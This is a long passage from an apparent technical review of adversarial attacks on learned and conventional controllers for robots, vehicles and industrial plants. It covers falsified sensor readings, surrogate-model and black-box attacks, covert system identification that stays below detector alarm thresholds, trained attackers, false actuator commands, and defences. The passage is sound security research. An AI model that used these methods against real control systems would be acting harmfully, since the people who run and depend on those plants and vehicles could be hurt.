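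The team also deliberately left a gap in the robot's training by limiting the pushes to within 45 degrees of its forward and backward directions. An attacker soon toppled it by pushing to the left. After the robot was trained against that attack, a new attacker succeeded by pushing to the right. A second round of training made the robot more resistant to pushes in both directions. The competition controller improved in the same way, and newly trained attackers then failed even with orientation errors of up to 5 degrees. The method is not guaranteed to find every weakness.

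### Many inputs and usable gradients

The competition controller also receives 208 measurements of ground height. Shi and colleagues suspect that these are vulnerable but did not attack them, because their method may be poorly suited to choosing so many values at once. In the linear model described earlier, coordinated changes to n inputs outdo random ones by a factor of about √n, so a large number of inputs makes an attack easier. An attack can still work with few inputs. The one on the real robot altered six numbers at a time, for which that factor is only 2.4, so most of its advantage probably came from coordination over time.

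Camera images give an attacker the most inputs to alter, but this exposure comes from the sensor, not the learned controller. A conventional controller that relies on a neural network to read the image exposes just as many pixels. In Xu and colleagues' hidden-pole experiment, both kinds of controller failed when the state estimate was poor.

Gradients, too, are mainly a convenience for attackers. For a linear controller, the matrix K provides the same information in a simpler form. Attacks can also succeed without gradients. The attacker that toppled the walking robots only had to run the controller in a simulator and observe the results, and the black-box attack in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) raised the average safety cost in simulated driving from 0.01 to 11.93.

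### Data, suppliers and connections

A learned controller needs records of the process, and often a supplier who trains and updates the model, whereas a conventional controller can run for years on a few fixed settings. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that gathering operational data in one place helps an intruder plan a more precise attack, and that readings that matter only briefly can remain in a model trained on them. Changes to the production process can make the model less accurate. Some industrial devices with built-in AI may need an internet connection to work, which can give intruders a way into equipment that previously had none.

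Unlike the other risks, these depend on how a company supplies and installs the controller. A small pre-trained model on an isolated device adds few new connections, and a conventional controller also becomes reachable if someone connects it to the internet. The agencies list these risks but don't measure how often attackers exploit them.

### Failures without a large neural network

A controller without a neural network can also have the weakness that made the walking robots fall. Shi and colleagues tried their method on a conventional model predictive controller, which uses a physical model of the robot to find the best sequence of commands for the next few moments, carries out the first command and then plans again. The robot was a simulated Unitree A1, which also has four legs. The attacker altered its steering commands and observations within the same limits as before, and succeeded.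 The paper reports neither a success rate for this attack nor the smallest alteration that would have been enough, so it doesn't establish which type of controller is weaker.

Another test keeps the learning but removes the large network. *Worrisome Properties of Neural Network Controllers and Their Symbolic Representations* (Cyranka, Church and Lessard, 2023) compares deep networks with short formulas that a person can read. One task was to swing a pendulum upright and hold it there. The researchers trained a deep network, then fitted formulas and a ten-neuron network to its behaviour and tuned these simpler controllers. They also included a formula published by other researchers. They tested the controllers by changing the numerical method the simulator uses to update the pendulum's motion, while keeping the time step at 0.05 seconds. The table gives the average total reward over 100 runs,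 where zero is the maximum.

| Controller | Simulator used in training | Changed simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Published formula | −150 | −703 |
| Fitted formula, tuned with gradients | −207 | −604 |
| Fitted formula, tuned by evolutionary search | −165 | −659 |
| Ten-neuron network | −157 | −304 |
| Deep network | −149 | −138 |

In the original simulator, the published formula looked as good as the deep network. In the changed simulator, some starting positions led to swinging that never settled. Cyranka and colleagues confirmed many such trajectories with computer-assisted proofs, using arithmetic that tracks every rounding error. For the published formula, they proved that the pendulum can oscillate forever even with time steps of 0.001 seconds. Steps that short follow the continuous physics closely, so a real pendulum would probably keep swinging too.

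The researchers' search found no stable endless oscillation for the deep network on this task, although some starting positions gave results far below its average. They suggest that robustness grows with the number of parameters, but their second task, swinging up a pole on a cart, complicates that claim. In one simulator, the worst trajectory for a 25-neuron network had a total reward of about −2.7 million, compared with −41,000 for a formula and +307 for the deep network. But with a shorter time step, one of the deep network's trajectories scored −396,000.

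This is good evidence that a readable controller is not necessarily safe. It is weaker evidence about whether learning is to blame, because the fitted formulas were copies of a trained network that an automated search then tuned, and no engineer had designed them with a stability margin in mind. The failures also came from changed simulators and unlucky starting states, not from false readings, though an attacker who knows of a bad trajectory could try to push the plant onto it.

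### What a fair comparison holds fixed

Measuring what learning adds requires testing a learned and a conventional controller on the same plant under the same attack. Several studies since 2025 come close. In *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty* (2025), an adversary chose errors in the aerodynamic model of a simulated aircraft. The learned controller strayed from its path by 2.77 metres on average, and the conventional one by 5.96 metres. With random errors, the averages were 2.29 and 4.98 metres, so the adversary increased both deviations by about a fifth. The learned controller may have done better largely because it had trained against adversarial errors of this kind. A fair comparison would prepare either both controllers for the attack or neither.

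The attacker should also put equal effort into each target. *Inverting Self-Triggered Control*, the jamming study mentioned earlier, tested one LQR and three learned controllers on each of three simulated plants. A learned attacker caused a crash in every episode with every controller. Simpler attackers did worse against the LQR. Regular bursts of jamming failed in 97 per cent of episodes on a pendulum, and a greedy attacker failed in 42 per cent on a drone. An engineer who tried only regular bursts might have concluded that the LQR protected the pendulum. The learned controllers in this study could also fall back on an LQR when a predicted state looked unsafe, so the comparison was not strictly between learned and conventional control.

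Part of the result depends on neither type. The paper derives a minimum for the number of time steps N that the attacker must jam:

N ≥ log(V_crit/V₀) / (2·log G)

V measures the squared distance from the target, V₀ is its value at the start, and V_crit is its smallest value at the edge of the safe region. G is the largest factor by which the distance can grow in one jammed step. The formula relies on a linear approximation of the plant and assumes only that the controller reduces V whenever its commands get through. For the pendulum, it gives a minimum of 9 jammed steps. In practice, a single block of jamming from the start had to last 30 steps to crash the LQR in at least 95 per cent of episodes.

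Learned controllers also vary widely in design. In *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Control for Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems* (Garcés, Rojas and colleagues, 2026), conventional controllers still run the system, and a learned policy adjusts their settings within fixed bounds. One of these controllers is a PID controller, which responds to the present error, its accumulated total and its rate of change. Under false data and interrupted signals, training with a reward for shrinking a combined measure of present and accumulated error gave the best resilience. Two other rewards led to faster training but less resilience. The paper concludes that no single method is best for resilience, cost and performance together.

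Even without an attacker, a single training run is poor evidence of how reliably a learned controller performs. *Augmenting PID Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a risk of outright failure among learned agents on an industrial test problem. A PID-based controller using settings that one of the agents had discovered matched the best agent's performance without that risk. Researchers comparing controllers should therefore repeat the training several times and report the failures along with the average performance.

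The controllers being compared must also perform equally well without an attack, because a controller that barely reacts to its sensors will also barely react to false readings. The attacker should have the same access to each controller and the same budget, measured in physical units such as degrees of orientation error. The attacker should also prepare separately for each controller, since a sequence that excites one control loop may barely disturb another. Reporting the smallest alteration that causes a failure would be more useful than reporting the damage at one arbitrary budget. Shi and colleagues add that researchers would have to show that each policy is the best its training method can produce for that robot. They also say that differences between robots and their sensors still make direct comparisons difficult.

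## How an attacker learns what the controller will do

The attacker who disturbed the balanced pole knew both the neural network and the plant, and few real attackers would. A company can keep a policy's weights secret, but the policy's behaviour is harder to hide. Its sensor readings and commands travel over a communications network, log files record its past behaviour, and other people can train a policy for the same task. An attacker can use any of these to build a surrogate model and prepare an attack on it.

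### Fitting a model to recorded signals

Engineers often fit a model of a plant to its measured inputs and outputs, which they call system identification. An eavesdropper can do the same. Khojasteh, Khina and colleagues (2018), in *Learning-based Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems*, analysed a simple case:

x(t+1) = a·x(t) + u(t) + w(t)

Here w is a random disturbance. The attacker sees every state x and command u but doesn't know a, which determines how fast deviations grow. Subtracting the command from the next state leaves a·x(t) plus noise, so least squares gives an estimate:

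â = Σ (x(t+1) − u(t))·x(t) / Σ x(t)²

The attacker later takes over the connection, sends the plant harmful commands and sends the controller invented readings v, computed with â in place of a. The detector uses the true a, so its residual is

w̃(t) + (â − a)·v(t)

where w̃ is noise that the attacker adds to make the readings look natural. The error in the copy thus appears in the residual, multiplied by the reading. Suppose the detector tolerates a deviation of δ from the expected variance, and the invented readings have a mean square of 1/β. In a long test, the attacker escapes detection if |â − a| is below √(δβ). After L observations, the probability of this is at least

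1 − 2/(1 + δβ)^(L/2)

With δβ = 0.11, as in one of the paper's examples, the guaranteed probability is 30 per cent after 20 observations, 75 per cent after 40 and 99 per cent after 100. These figures apply to an attacker who intercepts everything and knows the noise level, and to a plant with only one unknown number, which is fewer than real plants have.

An eavesdropper can also model the system from a recording with gaps. *Covert Attacks in Cyber-Physical Control Systems* (2016) used an optimisation algorithm to fit models of both the plant and its controller. With 20 per cent of the samples missing, the attack designed from those models made the plant overshoot by 45.94 per cent; the attacker's target was 50. *Intelligent Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems and Critical Infrastructures* (2025) notes, however, that such models can quickly become obsolete when the system changes, and the attacker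 must then start again.

### When the plant barely moves

Longer recordings don't always help. Suppose the attacker also doesn't know b, the strength with which commands act on the plant, and the controller always applies u = −kx. Leaving out the noise,

x(t+1) = a·x(t) + b·u(t) = (a − bk)·x(t)

The attacker can calculate k from any reading and its command, and so knows exactly what the controller will do. But the records reveal only the combination a − bk for the plant, not a and b separately. With k = 0.6, a plant with a = 1.1 and b = 1 looks the same as one with a = 1.7 and b = 2. If the target changes, the attacker can tell them apart, because the command is no longer a fixed multiple of the reading.

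*Wyner wiretap-like encoding scheme for cyber-physical systems* (2021) assumes that the operator has a better model than the eavesdropper, since only the operator can choose informative test signals. A learning controller can cancel that advantage because it deliberately moves the plant in many ways while it explores. *A Secure Learning Control Strategy via Dynamic Camouflaging for Unknown Dynamical Systems* (2021) treats exploration as the most vulnerable phase because an eavesdropper receives the same informative data as the controller.

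An attacker who can alter commands can also move the plant to learn how it responds. Mattos, Bhaya and colleagues (2026) simulated this for a small motor in *Iterative Behavioral Identification for Covert Misappropriation Attacks*. If a plant is linear, any stretch of its behaviour is a weighted sum of recorded stretches, provided enough of them are independent. The attacker can therefore predict the plant without writing down its equations. For stretches of 22 steps, 24 independent ones were enough. The attacker collected these overlapping stretches in 45 steps by adding small commands that made each new stretch independent of the earlier ones. The error in the attacker's copy of the plant fell to zero, but only because the simulation had no noise. According to the paper, noise would leave a lasting error.

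In *Covert System Identification Under Timing Constraints*, Mattos, Sobreira and colleagues (2026) found the attacker's first test much harder to hide on a physical motor running at a constant 1,500 revolutions per minute (rpm). The attacker changed the commanded speed slightly, timed the response and fitted a straight line relating the size of the change to the time it took. Using this line as a model, the attacker could subtract the expected response from the readings sent to the controller, leaving only the model's error visible. The first test had to be run without a model, and it scored 88 times one detector's alarm threshold even though it changed the speed by at most 7.5 rpm. Once the attacker had a model, tests of up to 30 rpm went undetected, but those of 60 rpm or more raised an alarm in every run. The straight line leaves out the motor's brief overshoot at each new speed.

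The team also used N4SID, a standard method for fitting linear models with an internal memory, but none of the resulting models let an attacker hide larger speed changes than the straight line did. For one change of 100 rpm, the alarm score with one of these models was 189 times as high as with the line. The motor's drive limits how fast the speed can change, which a linear dynamic model cannot represent, and this model had been fitted only to tests of up to 15 rpm. The detectors' thresholds were high because they had to tolerate the overshoot at start-up. Separate thresholds for steady running would be roughly a hundred times lower.

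### Imitating and querying a policy

An attacker can copy a neural policy by training another network to reproduce its recorded actions. Behzadan and Hsu (2019), in *Adversarial Exploitation of Policy Imitation*, did this with policies that balanced a simulated pole. They trained the copy on recorded states, actions and rewards, and also on its own trials in the same simulator. They then used the fast gradient sign method on the copy to alter inputs, and gave those inputs to the original. The table shows the number of steps, out of 500 in an episode, at which the original changed its action.

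| Algorithm that trained the original | 5,000 observations | 2,500 observations | 1,000 observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 175 | 78 | 3 |
| A2C | 156 | 151 | 22 |
| PPO2 | 174 | 113 | 75 |

The poor copies were still useful for choosing when to attack. In another experiment, Behzadan and Hsu used the copy's estimated Q-values to choose when to intervene and which action would do the most harm, assuming that the attacker could always force that action. Against the DQN policy, the attacker needed about 7 interventions per episode with a copy made from 5,000 observations and 11 with one made from 1,000, for almost the same loss of reward. A rough copy may therefore show when a policy is vulnerable but not which small change to its inputs will exploit the vulnerability.

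An attacker who can query the policy can choose the inputs and record the outputs instead of waiting for informative recordings. With n inputs, n + 1 queries are enough to find the whole gain matrix of a linear controller, but only the slope near one input for a neural network. Estimating one gradient for the four stacked game images described earlier would take 28,225 queries. On a running plant, every query is a false reading that the controller acts on. The attacker can avoid this by querying a separate unit of the same product.

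Some attackers need neither recordings of the controller nor queries to it. Huang and colleagues found that perturbations prepared on one policy also worked on policies trained in other runs, and even with other algorithms. An attacker who knows the task can therefore train a surrogate and prepare perturbations on it without observing the target.

The linear model from the first section shows why a poor surrogate can be enough. Suppose it gives the correct sign for a share p of the n weights, all of similar size m. The attacker's changes then move the output by

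εmn(2p − 1)

instead of εmn. A surrogate that is right about 60 per cent of the weights keeps only a fifth of the effect. With 28,224 inputs, this is still about 34 times the typical effect of random changes. With six inputs it is only about half the random effect, so the attacker gains almost nothing from the surrogate.

### An attack built from safe demonstrations

*Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* combines a surrogate policy with an estimate of which states are dangerous. The attack targets policies trained to earn reward while keeping the number of rule violations below a limit.

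The attacker starts with 20 recorded episodes of safe operation, which contain each observation, the action taken and the next observation. They also have a matching environment in which they can train their own policy and see the task reward. They don't see the target policy's weights or send it test queries, and they don't know the safety rule. During the attack, they can read and alter every number the target policy receives.

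To infer the rule, the attacker compares the recorded states with those that their own policy visits. A network learns to give recorded states a score of −1 and the others +1. The attacker then trains their policy to earn reward while avoiding high scores, and goes through the cycle twice. The idea is that a policy trained for reward alone takes risks that the safe policy avoids, so a high score suggests danger. Another network, f, learns from the recordings to predict the next observation. At each step the attacker looks for the perturbation δ, between −ε and ε for each input, that maximises

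ĉ(f(y, π̂(y + δ)))

where π̂ is the attacker's policy and ĉ is the danger score. The true observation y goes into f because a false reading changes the action, not the present state of the plant.

The table gives the average safety cost per episode of up to 300 steps, at the largest budget reported for each task.

| Simulated task | Without attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Car on a circular course | 1.1 | 124.8 |
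| Car on a straight course | 0.1 | 256.6 |
| Drone on a circular course | 0.2 | 54.8 |
| Drone on a straight course | 0.0 | 256.1 |

The study tested the attack on five tasks, including the simulated driving task mentioned earlier, with three budgets for each. The attack did more damage than random perturbations in 12 of the 15 cases, and in 7 of those 12 it also did more damage than attacks that used the target's own estimates of reward and cost. It did less damage than random perturbations in the other 3 of the 15, all on the straight courses with smaller budgets. In simulated driving, the reward fell only from 256.5 to 246.7 at the largest budget, so an operator who monitored only task performance would have noticed little.

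The team then attacked a small wheeled robot on an indoor track. Its policy received 128 numbers that summarised the camera image, plus its speed and turning rate. The attacker altered these numbers inside the computer, not the scene in front of the camera. The robot left the track in 17 of 19 runs under attack. It stayed on the track in all 20 runs without an attack and all 5 with random perturbations of the same size. Two other attacks, which used the same surrogate but only tried to change the robot's actions as much as possible, forced it off the track in 10 of 25 runs.

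### Defences against the demonstration-guided attack

According to the paper's abstract, one defence "reduces attack cost". Attack cost here is the safety cost that the attack causes, not the effort it takes, so a lower figure is better for the defender. The paper compares an undefended policy with six hardened ones from earlier research. Adversarial training exposes the policy to altered observations, while regularisation penalises the policy when a small change in its observation changes its actions. The table shows the safety cost under attack with ε = 0.10.

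| Policy | Car, circular | Drone, circular | Drone, straight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 96.8 | 43.2 | 65.6 |
| Trained against reward-seeking attacks | 66.6 | 29.1 | 210.3 |
| Trained against cost-seeking attacks | 65.1 | 43.2 | 108.2 |
| Trained with random noise | 71.9 | 46.7 | 259.2 |
| Regularised, variant "kl" | 56.1 | 15.3 | 28.6 |
| Regularised, variant "klmc" | 0.8 | 9.9 | 0.0 |
| Regularised, variant "klmr" | 31.3 | 13.8 | Excluded |

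Adversarial training helped on the car task but made the drone on the straight course more vulnerable. Regularisation reduced the damage in every case tested, but on the straight drone course it cut the reward without an attack from 1,137 to 553, and the team excluded one variant because it earned almost no reward. Each figure comes from a single trained policy.

Driving more cautiously also helped. Some policies drove the car more slowly on the straight course and earned 721 to 794 points without an attack, compared with 853 for the undefended policy. Their safety cost was zero at attack budgets up to 0.10 and 29 to 68 at 0.20, compared with 257 for the undefended policy at 0.20.

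The team also tried corrupting the demonstrations with noise or random behaviour before the attacker saw them. On the circular drone course, this reduced the damage in 14 of 15 cases but made the recordings much less useful for legitimate training. On the straight course, it increased the damage 2.4-fold to 25-fold at the two smaller budgets. The attacker's models of the plant and policy became much less accurate, but this did not reliably weaken the attack.

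### Disturbing what an eavesdropper records

Fernandes, Cecílio and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Based Defensive Poisoning Against System Identification Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems*, chose the disturbance deliberately instead of adding random noise. Their eavesdropper records a simulated motor's commands and speeds and trains a neural network to predict the next speed. The defender first trains 30 networks on the same task and calculates how changing each recorded speed would affect their prediction errors. The average of these gradients, G, gives the disturbance at sample j:

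δⱼ = ε·Gⱼ / max|G|

The defender adds it only during the two seconds after the motor's target changes, when the signals reveal the most about the motor. Altering a quarter of those samples was nearly as effective as altering all of them.

The motor switched between 0 and 1 radian per second, and the largest alteration was between 0.05 and 0.20. Networks trained on clean data had a typical error of about 0.004. Fernandes and colleagues measured the attacker's loss of accuracy as the largest prediction error over two seconds on clean signals. For neural networks, the chosen disturbance typically caused 2.1 and 2.4 times as much error as two kinds of random disturbance of equal strength. For models fitted with N4SID, which the defender had not targeted, the ratios were 9.1 and 8.5. The neural network averages omit eight models with extreme errors, all trained on randomly disturbed data, so they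 somewhat understate the effect of random noise. The N4SID comparison omitted no models.

The experiment did not measure how much the method worsens control, because the team intends it for decoys, which are imitation plants that operators set up to attract intruders. A decoy has no physical process to disrupt. A working controller would respond to the altered readings as it would to any false readings, and its control loop could amplify them. The attacker might also notice the disturbance, because it repeats after every change of target and would stand out if the attacker averaged many such changes. Fernandes and colleagues did not test whether the less accurate model makes a later attack easier to detect.

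### What secrecy buys

In tests on the wheeled robot, hiding the policy's weights gave much less protection against an attacker who knew which states to aim for. The tests measured the share of a run's 300 steps in which the robot broke a speed or turning limit, or which it did not drive because it had left the track. An attack that only tried to change the robot's actions raised this share to 83.9 per cent with the real policy's gradients, but to 34.7 per cent with the surrogate's. The attack that used the inferred safety rule raised it to 81.9 and 65.2 per cent respectively, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

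Operators can also conceal the signals by encrypting them or adding noise. To fit a model from encrypted signals, an eavesdropper has to break enough samples, and *Sample Identifying Complexity of Encrypted Control Systems Under Least Squares Identification* (2022) analyses how many that takes. *Infinite Horizon Privacy in Networked Control Systems* (2023) uses noise to minimise what the signals reveal while capping the increase in control cost. But Khojasteh and colleagues warn that a strong added signal may speed up an attacker's learning, because it moves the plant more. They designed a signal that lowered the attacker's chance of success in one example, at a higher control cost. *Analysis, detection and control of secure and safe cyber-physical control systems* (2026) proposes a disturbance that the controller compensates for, and claims that this fully preserves performance.

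Restricting access to a controller helps little if the attacker can get the same knowledge elsewhere. Published software may let an attacker train a similar policy or download the policy itself. Four of the five simulated targets in the demonstration-guided study were policies that other researchers had released. If a supplier installs the same model at many sites, an attacker who obtains one unit can query it without access to any of the plants.

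An attacker can learn as much from stored plant data as from live signals, and the data need not come from the target. In the demonstration-guided study, recordings from a different safe policy for the same task worked about as well as the target's own, with a median damage ratio of 1.03. The study did not test recordings from a different task or plant. An operator who discovers a leak usually cannot change the plant's physics, so what the attacker learned about them stays accurate. Retraining the policy makes an exact copy outdated, but Huang and colleagues' results suggest that some perturbations would still work on the retrained policy.

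## Falsifying the controller's readings and commands during operation

An attacker who has copied a policy, or can run one in a simulator, still has to decide what to do at each control step. Each false reading, false command or blocked command changes the plant's state, which affects how much harm the next one can do.

### The state-adversarial decision process

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, gave the problem of false readings a mathematical form. Their state-adversarial Markov decision process adds two things to the ordinary one described earlier. The function ν gives the false state that the attacker reports, and the set B(s) contains the false states that the attacker may report when the true state is s. One step runs as follows:

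1. The plant is in state s.
2. The attacker chooses a false state ν(s) from B(s).
3. The policy receives ν(s) and takes action a with probability π(a|ν(s)).
4. The plant moves from the true state s to s′ with probability T(s, a, s′), and the policy earns the reward R(s, a, s′).

Suppose a tank holds 2.0 metres of water and B(s) contains every level within 0.1 metres of that. The attacker can report 1.9 metres, which makes the policy pump water into a tank that already holds enough.

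The attacker wants the policy's return, the expected discounted sum of its rewards, to be as low as possible. If the policy stays fixed, the lowest return V(s) that the attacker can force from state s satisfies

V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a|ŝ)·Σₛ′ T(s, a, s′)·(R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′))

The false state ŝ appears only in the policy because the attacker changes the policy's input, not the plant's actual state. Zhang and colleagues proved that starting with a guess for V and repeatedly replacing it with the value of the right-hand side converges to the true V. For a small problem with known probabilities, this gives the exact worst case.

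The attacker picks the worst errors for the particular policy in use, whereas the errors in a model of a noisy sensor follow a fixed probability distribution whatever the policy is. An ordinary Markov decision process has a policy that is best in every state and needs no randomness, but neither property is guaranteed under attack. In a three-state example from the paper, the policy that is best without an attacker gets no reward once the attacker reports a wrong state at every step. A policy that acts at random still gets some reward because it ignores its readings. Sometimes no policy that relies only on the current reading is best in every state, so the designer has to accept a worse result in some states to get a better one in others.

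The paper also limits how much return an attacker can take away. The loss is at most α times the largest distance between the policy's action probabilities for a true reading and for a permitted false one, where

α = 2·(1 + γ/(1 − γ)²)·max|R|

The distance runs from 0, for identical probabilities, to 1. With a discount factor of 0.99, α is about 19,800 times the largest reward. The discounted rewards add up to at most 100 times the largest reward in either direction, so no attack can change the return by more than 200 times that reward. The limit is therefore informative only if false readings shift the action probabilities by a distance of less than about 0.01. It is still a reason to train policies that choose similar actions for similar readings.

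### Greedy and planning attackers

Suppose an attacker has two steps in which to harm a water tank's operator. One false reading makes the pump waste energy, which causes a loss of 2 and leaves the water level unchanged. Another causes no immediate loss but lets the water rise to just below the rim, so that the next false reading causes an overflow and a loss of 10.

| Attacker | Harm in step 1 | Harm in step 2 | Total |
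|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, always takes the largest immediate harm | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Planning, works backwards from the end | 0 | 10 | 10 |

With one step left, the attacker can do harm of 2 from the normal level and 10 from just below the rim. With two steps left, an attacker at the normal level can do 2 now and 2 at the next step, or 0 now and 10 at the next step. Discounting makes waiting less attractive, but the planning attacker still does better if 10γ exceeds 2 + 2γ, which is true when the discount factor γ is above 0.25.

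A greedy attacker can still consider an error's long-term effects on the plant. Some attacks do this using Q-values, which estimate the return after each action if the controller then carries on as usual. These estimates assume honest readings after the error, so they leave out any harm that takes two errors to produce. In the example, honest readings would let the controller bring the high water level down again without harm. The false reading that leads to the high level therefore appears harmless, and the attacker wastes energy twice instead.

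Simpler attacks don't account for consequences. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) describes a common one, which looks for the input change, within a set limit, that most alters the network's output.

The planning attacker's problem has the same structure as the one that the controller's designers solved. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, used this to build an attack. From the attacker's side, the fixed policy and the plant together form one environment. Its state is the true state s, and the attacker's action is the false state ŝ. The next state follows with probability

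T̂(s, ŝ, s′) = Σₐ π(a|ŝ)·T(s, a, s′)

The attacker's reward is the negative of the policy's reward, with a large penalty for any ŝ outside B(s). The attacker's problem is then an ordinary Markov decision process, so the attacker can use any reinforcement learning algorithm to search for a good attack. The construction assumes that the policy is fixed and has no memory. If the policy remembers earlier readings, the attacker's state must include that memory.

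### What trained attackers achieved

The attacker in the 2021 experiments was a neural network that received the true state and proposed a change to it. A program limited the change to the permitted size and passed the altered state to the policy, and the simulator carried out the policy's action. After many such steps, the learning algorithm adjusted this network to lower the policy's reward. Training the network requires running the policy many times, but not access to its weights or gradients. During the attack, the attacker has to read every true value before replacing it.

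The targets were simulated robots that earn reward mainly for moving forward. Two of the other attacks in the table are stronger than random noise. One picks the false reading that most changes the policy's action, and the other uses Q-values the attacker has estimated separately. Each figure is an average over 50 episodes.

| Robot | Budget ε | No attack | Random noise | Largest change of action | Estimated Q-values | Trained attacker |
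|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.075 | 3,167 | 2,101 | 1,410 | 794 | 636 |
| Walker2d | 0.05 | 4,472 | 3,007 | 2,869 | 1,336 | 1,086 |
| Ant | 0.15 | 5,687 | 5,261 | 1,759 | 268 | −872 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.15 | 7,117 | 5,486 | 1,836 | 489 | −660 |

Ant is a four-legged robot whose policy receives 111 numbers. Random noise reduced its reward by about 7 per cent, and the action-based attack reduced it by 69 per cent. The trained attacker made it move backwards. On Hopper and Walker2d, most of the improvement over the action-based attack came from estimating the consequences of one wrong action, and planning for later attacks added less. The comparison somewhat favours the two strongest methods, because Zhang and colleagues tried many settings for each and report the lowest reward they found. The budgets apply to rescaled readings, and the attacker may alter every reading at every step.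 An attacker with access to only a few sensors might achieve much less.

A policy can look robust if it is tested only with weak attacks. A different Walker2d policy in the 2020 paper earned a reward of 4,620 without an attack. Its reward stayed above 4,450 under random noise, an attack that used the value estimates from the policy's own training, and an attack that sought the largest change of action. An attack that used separately estimated Q-values reduced it to 914. A tester who had tried only the first three attacks would have reported a loss of at most 3 per cent.

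An attacker may not need to plan ahead when the policy receives images. In the same paper, a policy that won every game of Pong by 21 points lost every game by 21 once an attacker altered each image separately. No pixel changed by more than 1/255 of the full range, which is one brightness level in an ordinary image file. These changes therefore remain after conversion to that format, unlike the smallest ones that Huang and colleagues made.

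Planning attacks don't depend on a flaw in a neural network either. In the 2021 paper, a computer calculated the best route through a small grid exactly, using a table with one entry per square. The attacker could report any of the four neighbouring squares as the agent's current position. Without an attack, the agent following this policy went straight to its target. Under attack, it repeatedly entered a trap, losing a point each time. The policy gave the correct move for every true position, but making that move from a neighbouring square could take the agent into the trap.

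### Attacks at chosen moments

Altering every reading is conspicuous and requires constant access. *Spatiotemporally Constrained Action Space Attacks On Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lee, Ghadai and colleagues, 2019) describes two alternatives that Lin and colleagues proposed in 2017. One is to attack only when the policy's best and worst actions differ in probability or value by more than a threshold. When the difference is small, a wrong action probably does little harm, so the attacker need not intervene.

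An attacker following this rule waits for a dangerous state but does not steer the plant into one. In the tank example, an attacker who acts only when an error would carry a penalty of at least 5 does nothing at the normal level, and so never gets the chance to cause the overflow. To steer the plant, the attacker can use Lin and colleagues' other strategy, which predicts future images, searches for a sequence of actions that leads to a chosen state, and then alters the inputs to produce those actions. Lee and colleagues suspect that this strategy would not scale well, because it combines a video prediction model with a search over many possible sequences.

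The threshold rule needs less computation and can work well on an unstable plant, which moves towards danger by itself. One example is the balancing pole from the previous section, where Behzadan and Hsu attacked the control policy by forcing a few actions.

### False commands to the actuators

When an attacker changes commands instead of readings, the controller still receives true readings, so it counteracts the resulting errors. In the earlier example, with plant x(t+1) = 1.1x(t) + u(t) and gain k = 0.6, the controller halves the effect of a false command at every later step, as it does with a false reading. If the attacker adds 0.1 to every command, the plant settles 0.2 away from its target, because the controller limits the error but cannot remove it while the attack continues.

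Real attackers may also have to decide when to interfere and with which actuators. Suppose an attacker has a total budget of 5 units of false command over five steps, and each unit causes 0.1 units of harm in four of the steps but 2 in the other. Spreading the budget evenly causes 2.4 units of harm, while using it all on the sensitive step causes 10. If there are several actuators, the attacker must also choose how to divide the budget among them.

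Lee and colleagues compared these two ways of spending a budget in their 2019 paper. Their greedy attack has a fixed allowance b for each step. Their look-ahead attack has a total B for the next H steps, with b = B/H to make the comparison fair. At each step, the look-ahead attacker

1. runs a copy of the policy and plant for the rest of the H steps,
2. calculates for every step which change of command would most reduce the policy's expected reward,
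3. divides the remaining budget among the steps and actuators according to the size of those changes, and
4. applies only the change for the present step, then repeats the process.

This attack requires the policy's weights, an accurate simulator and the ability to alter commands. In the published procedure, the copy carries out the policy's own commands, without the attacker's changes. The attack can therefore find sensitive moments on the controller's normal path, but it does not account for how one false command could set up a later one.

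One target was a policy for Lunar Lander, a game in which a spacecraft must land gently. With a total budget of 3 over five steps, only the look-ahead attack reduced the reward noticeably. With a budget of 5, the greedy attack also had a clear effect, and the look-ahead attack reduced the reward severely. Spreading the same total over ten steps generally weakened the attacks. The look-ahead attack's advantage shrank at larger budgets, where both attacks did about as much damage as they could.

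The attack also showed that the vertical engine mattered more than sideways thrust. In most episodes, it used more of its budget on the vertical engine. In one episode, the spacecraft touched down and then lifted off again, and the attacker kept it hovering until time ran out. By then, pushing the spacecraft sideways would not have lowered the reward any further.

### Steering a vehicle to the attacker's own goal

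An attacker may want to cause a particular result rather than minimize the controller's reward. The policy's weights are of little help here, since they encode only what serves the controller's goal. Lee, Esfandiari and colleagues (2020) therefore trained an attacking agent by reinforcement learning in *Targeted Query-based Action-Space Adversarial Policies on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*. The agent gained reward for bringing a simulated vehicle closer to a location the attacker chose, and lost reward when the vehicle reached its original destination. It had no access to the policy's weights but trained with a working copy of the policy and its environment.

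One version of the attacker observed the controller's readings and commands, while the other observed only the commands. Both also knew how far the vehicle was from the attacker's location. Whenever the vehicle reached either goal, the simulator generated a new pair of goals. The table gives the average number of goals reached in an episode of 1,000 steps.

| Vehicle | Attacker observes | Attacker's goals | Controller's goals |
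|---|---|---|---|
| Simple robot | Readings and commands | 6.2 | 2.7 |
| Simple robot | Commands only | 11.1 | 0.8 |
| Car | Readings and commands | 1.5 | 3.6 |
| Car | Commands only | 5.5 | 4.7 |

Attackers that observed only the controller's commands did better than those that also observed its sensor readings. On the simple robot, training succeeded for four of five attackers in the first group and two of five in the second. The size of the difference is uncertain because there were so few attackers and results varied widely between episodes. Lee and colleagues suggest that the commands already contain what the attacker needs and that the extra readings acted as noise during training. An ideal attacker could ignore unhelpful readings, so the result reflects how hard the attack is to learn, not the value of the information. The experiment shows that an attacker can redirect some learned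 controllers without knowing their sensor readings.

Across 20 car policies, those that often used the strongest available commands were harder to redirect. However, controllers that keep switching between extremes wear out machinery. Against false readings, a smooth response usually helps instead, so a policy that does well against one kind of attack may do badly against the other.

### Blocking commands

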